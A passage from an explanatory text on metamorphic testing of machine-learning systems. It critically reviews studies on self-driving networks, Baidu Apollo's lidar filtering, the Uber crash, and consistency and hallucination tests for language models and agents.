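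An invariance test of a trained model measures robustness, which is how consistently the model gives the same answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. For a photograph classifier, testers might tilt the image or change its brightness. For driving systems they alter road scenes, and for language models they reword the text to be classified. They use the violation rate, the share of tests in which the answer changes, to compare models or decide which training data to add.

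A bug can even improve a program's score on such a test. Suppose the first feature in the five-case example is a photograph's brightness, which should not affect the label. Raising the new case's brightness from 2 to 6 makes C, D and A the nearest cases, so the correct program changes its answer from "red" to "blue" and fails the test. The faulty program compares only second features, so it ignores brightness, answers "blue" both times and passes.

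## Testing driving systems

A camera-based driving system returns a steering angle instead of a label, and several slightly different angles may be safe on the same stretch of road. Nobody can list the right angle for every road in every kind of weather. But a road bends just as sharply in rain as in sunshine, so the steering angle should barely change when only the weather or the lighting in the image does:

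|P(t(x)) − P(x)| ≤ ε

Here P is the driving system, x is the original image, t changes the weather or lighting, and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept.

This is an expected property, since no learning algorithm guarantees it. It applies only to steering, because a sensible driver slows down in heavy rain.

### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three neural networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company. The networks turned camera images into steering angles of up to 25 degrees either way, but did not control the brakes or the accelerator.

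The researchers changed the brightness and contrast of the images; shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred them; and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. A search program also combined changes, keeping a new image if it activated neurons that earlier images had not. On 100 source images, the search raised the share of activated neurons in one part of Chauffeur from 46 to 88 per cent. It is less clear that activating more neurons helps to find faults. The share of activated neurons was strongly correlated with the steering angle in Epoch (0.78), but hardly at all in Chauffeur and Rambo (−0.10 and −0.11).

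To avoid reporting harmless differences, Tian and colleagues based their tolerance on the network's usual error. If y is the human label for the original image, the altered image passes when

(y − P(t(x)))² ≤ m × MSE.

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and m is a multiplier that the tester chooses.

This test compares the network's output with a label rather than with another of its outputs, so strictly speaking it is not a metamorphic relation. The weather relation only justifies reusing the original label for the altered image. A network can't pass by making the same steering error on both images, but the method requires labelled images and may attribute to the weather an error that the network was already making. That was probably uncommon, since the network's mean squared error was 0.41 on the images that failed and 0.035 on their originals.

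The tolerance was also wide. The networks' angles are scaled so that 25 degrees counts as 1, and Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06. If that error is on the same scale, setting m to 5 allows Chauffeur to be wrong by √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. The formula gives less accurate networks a wider tolerance. Epoch, with an error of 0.10, could be almost 18 degrees off, while Rambo, with 0.05, could be 12.5 degrees off.

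Some changes alter the correct answer. An image shifted sideways may look as if the car has drifted in its lane, so the system should steer back. Tian and colleagues therefore counted violations from the seven simple changes only at settings where the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This filter removes many tests in which the correct answer has changed, but it also removes any valid test change that the network handles badly on most images. They did not apply it to fog, rain or the combinations found by the search.

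| Multiplier m | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combinations from the search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

The table counts what Tian and colleagues call erroneous behaviours, with the filter set to allow a difference in error of 0.03. Their main result is the total of 6,339 for m = 5. Of these, 4,112 came from Rambo in fog, so almost two thirds may reflect a single weakness in one network.

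Tian and colleagues checked the reported cases by eye and judged 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false positives because the steering was safe. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. It also doesn't show how many of the foggy images looked like real fog.

They then retrained Epoch with about two thirds of the foggy and rainy images. On the rest, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But the same filters produced both the training and the test images, so Epoch may have learned to handle the filters rather than real fog and rain.

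### DeepRoad

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, criticised DeepTest's fog and rain images as unrealistic. DeepTest created fog by dimming a photograph and mixing in a smoke effect, and rain by drawing lines over the picture, although real rain also wets the camera and blurs the image. They argued that such images make it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the network or from the test.

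They used a neural network to generate the weather instead. Photographs of the same road from the same spot in sunshine and in snow are hard to get, so they chose a method called UNIT, which learns from two unrelated sets of images. One set came from Udacity's sunny drives, and the other from YouTube videos of driving in heavy snow or hard rain. UNIT has these parts:

1. An encoder for each kind of weather turns an image into a list of numbers that describes its content.
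2. A generator for each kind of weather turns such a list back into an image.
3. A third network for each kind of weather tries to tell generated images from real ones, and training rewards the generator for fooling it.
4. Training also requires that an image converted from sun to snow and back should match the original.

UNIT adds snow to a sunny image by encoding it with the sunny encoder and decoding it with the snowy generator. Zhang and colleagues compared a driving network's steering angles for the original and snowy images, without using a label. They tested Chauffeur and two other networks from the Udacity community.

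| Network | Snow, change over 10° | Snow, change over 40° | Rain, change over 10° | Rain, change over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain look suspicious. Every change of more than 10 degrees was also a change of more than 40 degrees. If this network had the same 25-degree limit as those in DeepTest, it must have swung from nearly full lock on one side to nearly full lock on the other 5,279 times, or else produced angles beyond that limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn was unstable because it does not use earlier images. Another possible cause is that Autumn steers by the apparent motion between images. If UNIT draws the rain slightly differently in each frame, it may create false motion, and many of the violations would then be false positives.

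Both studies showed how to test a driving network on thousands of unlabelled or relabelled scenes, but they provide little evidence about today's cars. Zhang and colleagues describe the networks as quite simple and the dataset as relatively small, and expect a more robust network trained on more data to produce far fewer violations.

### Laser scans in Baidu Apollo

*Metamorphic testing of driverless cars* (Zhou and Sun, 2019) tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that was already controlling cars on the road. Apollo uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each scan in the tests normally contained more than 100,000 points. Apollo uses a detailed map to discard points outside the region of interest, meaning the roads and junctions where the car can drive. A neural network then finds obstacles among the remaining points.

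A few stray points outside that region, from an insect or sensor noise, should not make an obstacle on the road disappear. If O is the set of obstacles detected in the original scan and O′ the set detected after the tester adds points outside the region, then every obstacle in O must also be in O′. Zhou and Sun checked a simpler condition, that the number of obstacles did not fall. They took 1,000 scans at random for each of three series of tests and added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points to each scan:

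- With 10 added points, the number of obstacles fell in 27 scans (2.7 per cent).
- With 100, it fell in 121 scans (12.1 per cent).
- With 1,000, it fell in 335 scans (33.5 per cent).

In one case, ten added points made a pedestrian disappear. In another, 1,000 points made three cars disappear.

Counting obstacles misses some violations, because a new false obstacle can offset a lost real one. But a fall in the count doesn't always mean Apollo lost a real obstacle. It may have detected a false one in the original scan, or merged two neighbouring cars into one. Zhou and Sun also left out the part of Apollo that tracks obstacles from scan to scan, which might keep track of an obstacle missed in a single scan. The figures therefore don't measure how often a car would fail to detect someone.

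The relation is stricter than those about weather, since it follows from Baidu's description of the filter. If the filter removed every added point, the neural network would receive the same data both times. Some added points must therefore have affected the result, unless the software's output varies between runs on the same data. A series with no added points would have measured that variation, but the rise from 2.7 to 33.5 per cent makes variation an unlikely explanation for most of the violations. Apollo's developers confirmed the problem and suggested training the network on altered data. Retraining would help if the network had learned the wrong function, but a faulty filter would need a code fix.

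Other researchers have since tested Apollo's camera software and more kinds of laser data. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) changed the brightness in parts of a road scene and found that the software detected obstacles inconsistently. *LiRTest* applies weather effects and geometric changes to laser scans.

*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes a test for driving systems in which cars share their scans. The tester inserts an object into the scene and requires the new detections to equal the old ones plus the inserted object. The tester knows where that object is, so a system that detects nothing at all will fail. The relation holds only if the new object doesn't hide an old one. A lorry placed in front of a cyclist could make a correct system miss the cyclist.

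### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhou and Sun had reported the Apollo problem to Baidu eight days earlier. They had no access to Uber's software, but they noted that Apollo uses the same type of lidar sensor as the Uber car. They saw the crash as a reason to ask whether software could misread a sensor's data and miss a pedestrian, and their tests showed that it could. They concluded that the crash showed conventional testing was inadequate, and that metamorphic testing could help.

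The crash investigators found a different kind of failure, in which the car detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, but didn't stop. In May 2018, well before Zhou and Sun's article appeared, Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reported preliminary findings that the car's radar and lidar had observed her about six seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's full account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), puts the first detection at 5.6 seconds before impact.

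The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed her classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the crash already required braking beyond the limits Uber had set. It then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had programmed because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, avoiding the crash still required braking beyond the limits, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed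 Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

The Apollo fault therefore doesn't explain the crash. Zhou and Sun's relation detects when obstacles disappear, but Herzberg did not disappear from the lidar data. Uber's software might well have failed a more relevant test, which would place the same pedestrian first on a crosswalk and then away from one, and require the car to brake no later in the second case.

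### Whole systems in simulation

Testing when a car brakes requires more than a set of recorded images, because the next image in a recording stays the same whatever the system does. In a simulator, the system's decisions determine which images it receives next, so small errors can add up. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second with its heading off by 2 degrees moves about a metre sideways in two seconds. In a simulator, the tester can therefore write relations about the car's whole path and speed.

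Suppose a simulated car travels at 14 metres per second towards a red light 100 metres ahead. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres to stop, so it starts braking at the 80-metre mark. The tester adds a pedestrian at the 70-metre mark and requires the car to brake earlier. A car that starts braking at the 60-metre mark satisfies this relation but still hits the pedestrian at nearly 10 metres per second. The tester should also check for collisions, which a simulator can detect without a second run. Relations are more useful for mistakes that don't end in a crash, such as a car that swerves for no reason.

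*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses 11 relations of this type from earlier research. One requires the car to slow down when day changes to night. Another requires a car that is avoiding an obstacle to keep the same steering when the tester adds other road users. These relations are easy to understand but not always true. A car that relies on lidar can detect obstacles equally well in the dark, and a car should steer differently if the tester adds a cyclist in its escape path.

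Even a mistake in the transformation can lead to a useful discovery. Zhou and Sun describe a simulation in which researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering rotated a drone's surroundings and expected it to fly the same way relative to them. In some orientations, the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had rotated every object except the sun, which cast a shadow on the landing pad. This was technically a false positive, since the two scenes were not equivalent. But real landing pads have shadows too, and the researchers switched to a vision sensor that was less sensitive to light.

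Route planning is easier to test because it needs no simulated road. A route that avoids tolls must not be better than the best route with tolls allowed, since the planner could have chosen it anyway. Zhou and Sun had earlier used relations like this to find many bugs in Google Maps. One bug produced a 4.9-mile route between two points almost in the same place.

Language models can now do some of the tester's work. In *AutoMT* (2025), language-model agents extract relations and store each one with a road type, a change to make and the car's expected behaviour. A model that can read images then describes a driving scene by its time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects. Another agent looks up a relation that fits the description and creates the follow-up scene. If the description leaves out something, such as a parked lorry, the agent may choose a relation that doesn't hold for that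 scene.

### Whether the altered scenes are valid

The large counts from DeepTest and DeepRoad depend on the assumptions that the altered images show plausible road scenes and that the correct steering angle has not changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good standard for judging realism, so they printed examples and let readers decide. They also acknowledge that their generated images may lose cars or trees. If the system had to steer around a car that is missing from the new image, the steering angle should change.

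Even a realistic image may show conditions that the system was not meant to handle. Uber did not allow its test cars in Tempe to drive themselves in heavy rain or snow. For a system with that rule, recognising a blizzard and handing over to a person matters more than steering well in it. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) requires each generated image to meet all the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. One of its relations requires the car to keep the same direction and steering angle when the lane is made narrower.

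The best evidence on validity comes from image classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five tools that generate images to make a classifier fail. It counts an image as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A dog with strange colours may look unrealistic but still be valid, while a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier. Two automated validators accepted 84 per cent of the generated images and agreed with the study's 220 human assessors 78 per cent of the time. Some valid images no longer matched their original label, so a classifier that gave a new answer may have been right.

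Automated validators check whether an image resembles the training data. SelfOracle, originally built for driving systems, uses a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, and SelfOracle rejects an image if the error is large. But testers often want to know how a system handles unfamiliar conditions. Riccio and Tonella found that the validators had trouble with simple images that differed from the original dataset but that people still considered valid.

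Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a similar check, which measured how far an image was from the sunny training images. At one threshold, it rejected all the rainy images and 85 per cent of the snowy ones, although these were frames from real videos. It also rejected 21 per cent of the sunny images. Such a check can warn a driver that the system is in unfamiliar conditions, but a tester can't use it to judge whether a snowy scene is realistic. Zhang and colleagues did not apply their check to their generated images.

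To estimate how many of DeepTest's 6,339 reported violations are invalid, a tester could show people a random sample and ask whether each image shows a plausible road and whether they would steer the same way as in the original image. If they rejected 20 out of 200, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that roughly 6 to 14 per cent of all the reported violations were invalid. Riccio and Tonella's figure of 16 per cent can't simply be applied to DeepTest, because they studied different images and a different task.

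## Testing language models

Researchers met the difficulty of comparing free text in machine translation before they began testing chatbots.

### Translation and CheckList

Cho and colleagues found no metamorphic tests of language software published before 2018. Some of the first ones tested translation programs.

In 2020, Pinjia He, Clara Meister and Zhendong Su introduced structure-invariant testing. The tester replaces one noun or adjective in a sentence with another that fits, translates both versions, and checks that the translations have similar structures. Suppose a program translates "the dog chased the cat" correctly, but translates "the dog chased the bird" to mean that the bird chased the dog. The structures differ, so the tester finds the error without a reference translation.

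The relation does not always hold. In French, "a red car" is *une voiture rouge*, but "a big car" is *une grande voiture*, so a correct program changes the word order when the tester changes the adjective. According to Cho and colleagues, 22 to 30 per cent of the violations reported with this method were false positives. The test also misses any mistake the program makes in both sentences, such as taking a river bank for a financial one.

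CheckList, also from 2020, organised such tests for many language tasks. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a matrix of linguistic abilities and types of test. Some of its tests are invariance relations, while others, called directional expectation tests, require the answer to change in a certain direction. For example, adding "the food was awful" to a restaurant review must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Researchers using CheckList found basic failures in commercial language software.

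### The LLMORPH experiment

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined relations for language software. They catalogued 191 relations from these papers, covering 24 tasks. Most of the relations require the output to keep the same meaning. The number of relations for a task doesn't show how well researchers have studied it, since one paper supplied 20 of the 32 relations for judging sentiment.

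Their tool, LLMORPH, applies 36 of the relations to four tasks:

- **Question answering:** answer a question using only a given passage.
- **Inference:** decide whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- **Sentiment:** score how positive or negative a text is.
- **Relation extraction:** name the relation between two people or things in a text.

Cho and colleagues tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral. All three are old by 2026 standards. Ordinary code produced the follow-up inputs for 15 of the relations, such as adding spaces or typing errors. Hermes 2 wrote them for the other 21, including paraphrasing. The study used 1,000 source inputs per task. Its main count is 561,267 metamorphic groups, although its tables add up to 549,548.

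Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, give an example from a later model, GPT-4o. The passage stated that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", because the passage didn't mention any. After the tool added some spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". (Glaciers do carve cirques, so the second answer is true, but the prompt had limited the model to the passage.)

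On average, 18 per cent of groups produced a violation. The rate was 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 per cent for Llama and 21 per cent for Hermes 2. It varied more between tasks, from 12 per cent for question answering to 32 per cent for relation extraction, and most of all between relations. One relation, which swaps two people in a question about how they are related, so that the answer "parent" should become "child", produced violations in 80 per cent of groups. For inference, only an outright contradiction violates two of the relations, and their violation rates round to zero. The 18 per cent average therefore depends heavily on which relations the tester includes, and is not a general measure of how inconsistent these models are.

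### False positives and repeated runs

Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62 per cent to be true positives. They took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. The share of true positives among all violations may therefore be higher or lower.

Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false positives. One relation adds a spelling mistake that a reader should be able to ignore, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other transformations were supposed to change the correct answer but altered the input too little to do so.

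Most of the other false positives came from the way LLMORPH compares outputs. It treats two texts as equivalent if their similarity score is above 0.8. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false positives occurred because the score was too low when one output was "unknown" and the other said the same thing in different words. In relation extraction, 24 per cent occurred because more than one answer can be correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer the first time and the other the second has not made a mistake. Natural language inference avoided these problems because the model chooses from three fixed answers.

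Language models can also change their answers at random. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 groups that had produced a violation and ran each nine more times on the same inputs. Over the ten runs, 28 per cent of the groups produced a violation every time, and 62 per cent did so at least six times. Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern. This seems too optimistic, because the other 38 per cent produced a violation in five runs or fewer. The researchers also lacked the computing time to repeat the groups that had passed. A group that produces a violation in three runs out of ten has a 70 per cent chance of passing a single run, so many such groups were probably among the passes.

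Repeating a test removes some false positives but not others. Among the violations checked by hand, 46 per cent of those caused by a faulty transformation recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21 per cent of the real ones. Repetition doesn't remove a flaw in the input, such as a misspelt question. False positives from the comparison of outputs recurred every time in at most 11 per cent of cases, because the model's outputs often happened to match in wording in another run. Keeping only the violations that recur in every run would therefore retain many caused by faulty transformations and discard most of the real errors.

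Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that one well-chosen relation can produce millions of tests and almost certainly costs less than labelling even a fraction of them. But reading the violations can take longer than labelling the source inputs. At a minute each, 99,099 violations would take about 1,650 hours to read, while 4,000 source inputs would take under 70 hours to label. The relations save labour only if the tester reads a small sample of the violations or uses the violation rate without reading any.

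### Comparing violations with labels

The four datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could check how often a violation coincided with a wrong answer to the source input:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Violation | 11% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of all groups. They appear to be averages over several breakdowns of the results, which would explain why they add up to 101 and why the share of violations is 21 per cent instead of 18.

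The source answer was wrong in 27 + 10 = 37 per cent of groups, and the relations flagged 10 of those 37, or about 27 per cent of the wrong answers. A source answer had about a 64 per cent chance of being right before any test. After a pass, the chance was 53 / (53 + 27), or about 66 per cent, so a user would have learned very little from the pass about whether to trust the answer.

Even those two percentage points come mostly from mixing the tasks together. In relation extraction, the models had many violations and also gave many answers that differed from the label. Pooling it with the easier tasks makes violations look like a better sign of wrong answers than they were within any one task. The study's separate results for each task give these figures:

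| Task | Wrong source answers flagged | Right source answers flagged | Right before the test | Right after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 21% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Question answering | 13% | 12% | 76% | 76% |
| Relation extraction | 34% | 31% | 13% | 14% |
| Sentiment | 28% | 27% | 82% | 82% |

The published shares are rounded to whole percentages, so the figures for flagged answers could be off by a few points. Still, within each task the tests flagged correct answers almost as often as incorrect ones.

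This is partly because the label belongs to the source input, while the error may be in the follow-up. If a model answers the original question correctly and the reworded one wrongly, the violation is real, but it counts here as a flagged right answer. Cho and colleagues regard these cases, 11 per cent of all groups, as evidence that relations find failures that labels miss. This is true if the tester checks only the original inputs. But when a relation requires the same answer for both inputs, the tester can reuse the label for the follow-up, as DeepTest did with steering angles.

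Other weaknesses in the data may hide a stronger link. In relation extraction, the labels allowed only one answer per question, which is probably the main reason 87 per cent of the source answers counted as wrong. For sentiment, LLMORPH allows a difference of 0.1 between two scores. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a change from 0.9 to 0.7 is a violation even though both scores are clearly positive. The false positives obscure the link further. Hermes 2 was also one of the models tested, and the follow-up inputs it had generated may have been unusually easy or hard for it.

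Inference results are the easiest of the four tasks to interpret because neither the outputs nor the labels need a similarity score. On this task, passing a metamorphic test raised the chance that an answer was right by less than one percentage point. However, these figures are for one relation at a time, and a tester could learn more by applying many relations to the same answer.

### Deriving questions from known facts

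A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a language model. One way to detect hallucinations is to start from facts that the tester already knows. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, describe a tool that works as follows:

1. It collects facts from Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Kyoto, located in, Japan".
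2. It derives new facts by logic. If Haruki Murakami is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, then he is in Japan. If Richard Brautigan influenced Murakami, then Murakami was influenced by Brautigan. The tool can also chain several rules together.
3. It turns each derived fact into a yes-or-no question, sometimes with the opposite wording, which reverses the correct answer.
4. It asks the model for an answer and a list of the facts behind it.
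5. It compares the relations and entities in the model's reasoning with those in the known facts, and reports a hallucination if either set overlaps too little.

Li and colleagues collected about 1.6 million facts and put 7,200 questions to six models. GPT-4 did best, with hallucinations in 24.7 per cent of its responses, compared with 42.1 per cent for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 59.8 per cent for the worst model. About half of the hallucinations came from faulty reasoning, and about 40 per cent from false facts. Questions about time were especially hard. In *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025), Zheng and colleagues extend the tool so that it can ask questions with numerical time limits.

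Checking a model's reasons catches errors that checking only its yes-or-no answer would miss. The small Llama 2 model correctly answered yes when asked whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war, since both served in the First World War. But its explanation gave Karbyshev's birth year as 1960 and said he had fought in Chechnya, although he died in 1945.

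The same check may flag a correct answer that rests on different true facts from those in the database. Li and colleagues estimate that 99.6 per cent of the hallucinations their tool reports are real. The tool classified all 270 sample responses correctly, and a standard formula for estimating a probability after an unbroken run of successes then gives 271/272. But they used the same 270 responses to choose the threshold for the comparison, so the tool may do worse on new ones. The tool also counts "I don't know" as a correct response, so a model that always said this would have a hallucination rate of zero.

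Li and colleagues call their method metamorphic testing, but unlike LLMORPH, their tool Drowzee compares the model's response with a known answer. Its logical rules connect facts about the world, so it can derive answers to new questions from facts already known, much as f(kx) = k f(x) extended one known output to others. Drowzee can therefore catch a consistent error, such as a false claim that a model repeats however the tester words the question. However, it works only where a database supplies the facts, so it can't test forecasts, for example.

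### Asking a model to judge its own answer

MetaQA needs no database. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, designed it for users who have only the model itself:

1. The model answers a question in a short sentence.
2. The same model writes several rewordings of that answer and several negations of it.
3. In separate queries, the model judges whether each of these statements is true, with "yes", "no" or "not sure".
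4. A rejected rewording scores 1, and so does an accepted negation. "Not sure" scores 0.5, and any other verdict scores 0. The average is the hallucination score, and the tool flags the answer if the score is at least 0.5.

Yang and colleagues compare MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, an earlier tool that repeats the original question and checks whether the answers disagree. In one example, a model gave the answer that people typically use about 10 per cent of their brains, which is a myth. The model repeated the myth nearly every time, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a score of only 0.2. But the model rejected the same statement when it had to judge whether it was true, so MetaQA gave the answer a score of 0.75 and flagged it.

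A faulty transformation lowered the score. One of the "negations", that 90 per cent of the brain is typically unused, restated the myth. The model rightly rejected it, but the tool counted the rejection as support for the original answer.

Yang and colleagues tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions, 817 of which came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. They corrected 238 of the TruthfulQA entries first, because the official answers were incomplete or out of date. GPT-4o answered about 148 of the 817 questions wrongly. The published scores for the two tools correspond to roughly these numbers:

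| Tool | Answers flagged | Of these, wrong | Wrong answers missed | Right answers among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | 92 | 68 | 80 | 89% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 52 | 32 | 116 | 85% |

Of the answers that passed MetaQA's check, 89 per cent were right, compared with 82 per cent of all answers. A pass was therefore more informative than in the LLMORPH experiment. One likely reason is that MetaQA combines about ten judgements of each answer. Another is that it prompts the model to judge whether a particular statement is true, which may bring out knowledge the model failed to use when it first answered. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different questions and models.

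MetaQA missed more than half of GPT-4o's wrong answers on TruthfulQA. On average across the three question sets, it caught 50 per cent of GPT-4o's wrong answers, and 70 per cent of the answers it flagged were wrong. SelfCheckGPT caught 31 per cent, and 63 per cent of the answers it flagged were wrong. If a model repeats a myth, accepts every rewording of it and rejects every negation, MetaQA gives the answer a score of zero and does not flag it. Zheng and colleagues identify such consistent hallucinations as a basic limitation of all methods that compare meanings in this way.

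The comparison may also have favoured MetaQA. SelfCheckGPT relies on random variation between answers, but Yang and colleagues report setting every model's temperature, which controls that randomness, to 0.1. They also report that 0.5 worked best for SelfCheckGPT among the temperatures they tried, so it is unclear which setting produced the published scores. Both tools processed much more text than a plain answer required, 14 to 16 times as much for MetaQA and even more for SelfCheckGPT.

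### Newer models, retrieval and agents

By April 2026, Zheng and colleagues had counted 70 studies that apply metamorphic testing to language models. Some of these tested newer models than LLMORPH did and still found inconsistencies. In a preliminary test of the PromptOps tool, small changes to yes-or-no questions made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash reverse their answers. The share reversed ranged from a small percentage to over 30 per cent, depending on the setting.

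Relations can also help show whether a model has memorised a test. Haq and Cabot gave 60 models 30 certification exams in software testing, then reordered the answer options, added irrelevant ones and replaced words with synonyms. A model that understands the subject should score about the same on both versions, so a lower score on the altered one may mean it has memorised the published questions. Cho and colleagues suspected memorisation in their experiment because the models sometimes did surprisingly well on badly garbled questions.

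Many products combine a language model with a search system, which finds relevant documents and passes them to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and a wrong answer can come from either part. MeTMaP tests the search. It uses sets of three sentences, such as these:

- The dog chased the cat.
- The cat was chased by the dog.
- The cat chased the dog.

The search system converts each sentence into a list of numbers and treats sentences with similar numbers as related. Each test uses three sentences. The second means the same as the first, and the third only has similar wording. The first sentence's numbers should be closer to the second's than to the third's, and the tester can check this without knowing what the numbers ought to be. MeTMaP reports many cases in which the system placed the first sentence closer to the third.

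MetaRAG tests the other part, the answer the model writes from the documents. It splits the answer into single claims, produces synonymous and opposite versions of each, and checks them against the retrieved text. For example, if a leaflet sets a limit of eight tablets a day and the model's answer says ten, the leaflet does not support the synonymous version "no more than ten tablets daily", so the tool can mark the claim as unsupported. Unlike MetaQA, MetaRAG can catch an invention that the model would repeat consistently, because the documents provide an independent reference. It can't detect when the leaflet itself is wrong or out of date.

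In a conversation, an answer may depend on earlier exchanges. Mortar, another tool in the survey, tests whether a chatbot uses these exchanges properly by shuffling, removing or repeating them. If a user asks who wrote *Emma* and then when she was born, repeating the first exchange should not change the second answer, but removing it should, because it would then be unclear who "she" is.

AI agents are harder to test because they take actions as well as produce text. ReliabilityBench compares the end states that an agent reaches. According to Zheng and colleagues, it measures whether repeated runs agree and whether the agent copes with altered requests and faults in its tools. Another benchmark, NoD-DGMT, places agents in simulated homes and tests whether they still choose the best plan after the scene or starting position changes. An agent could fail this test by sometimes taking a needlessly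 long route, even if it always completes its task.

Terragni suggests another relation for systems with several agents: changing the order in which the agents run should not change the final answer, provided their tasks allow it. The relation doesn't apply to an agent that checks a booking, for example, because it can't run before the agent that makes the booking.

Comparing end states also misses some failures. If an agent books the same wrong date for two versions of a request, the end states match and the test passes. If it books the right flight both times but sends the passenger's passport number to a stranger in one run, the test still passes unless the end state includes outgoing messages. The tester also has to reset every account and file between runs, or the first run will affect the second.

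### Repairing a model

Terragni points out that when a language model violates a metamorphic relation, developers can't trace the failure to particular lines of code, as they can with a failed compiler test. The cause may lie in billions of parameters, numbers the model learned from data its users have never seen, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "ignore extra spaces".

People who build a product around a model usually can't change the model, so Terragni suggests that they refine the prompt, filter the outputs or add other safeguards. If extra spaces cause violations, for example, a script can fix that problem completely by removing them before the model receives the input. Violations caused by paraphrases are harder to fix, because no script can reduce every question to a standard wording.

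A system can also correct some answers as it runs. DrHall, a tool in Zheng and colleagues' survey, obtains several answers in different ways, for instance in another language or with step-by-step reasoning, and chooses among them by vote. This can help when the errors differ between methods. Like the fault-tolerance scheme with four related inputs, it fails when most of the answers share the same mistake.

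Developers with access to the model can try to change what it has learned. Li and colleagues used model editing, which alters selected parameters to replace particular facts, and report promising results for fewer than 1,000 facts, but their database contained about 1.6 million. When they instead gave the model the relevant facts along with the question about Karbyshev and Bernacchi, it responded normally. Other developers fine-tune a model on examples of the failure, or train it to answer consistently. After any change to the model, the tester has to repeat all the earlier tests, because training that corrects one answer may alter others.

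Even without a repair, testers can use the violation rate as a warning. Terragni recommends that teams start with five to ten relations for their own product, run them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and watch for changes in the rate. False positives do less harm here, because a faulty transformation that the tester reuses will often produce the same false positive before and after the change. Small differences may be due to chance, though. If the rate is 18 per cent in 1,000 independent groups, and the tester draws 1,000 new groups after an update, the rate has to change by more than about 3.4 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Testers can usually detect smaller changes by using the same groups both times.

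A lower violation rate after an update may only mean that the model's errors have become more consistent, so a team should also check the model's accuracy on a few hundred inputs with known correct answers.

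## Checking answers that people cannot verify

For some tasks, nobody can supply even a few hundred known answers. The best chess engines rate positions better than any human can, and nobody can check a forecast about 2035 until then. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies metamorphic testing to tasks like these.

If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it answers 40 per cent for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing anything about football. Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that always hold, because they preferred missing some errors to reporting errors that weren't there.

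### Four relations for a chess engine

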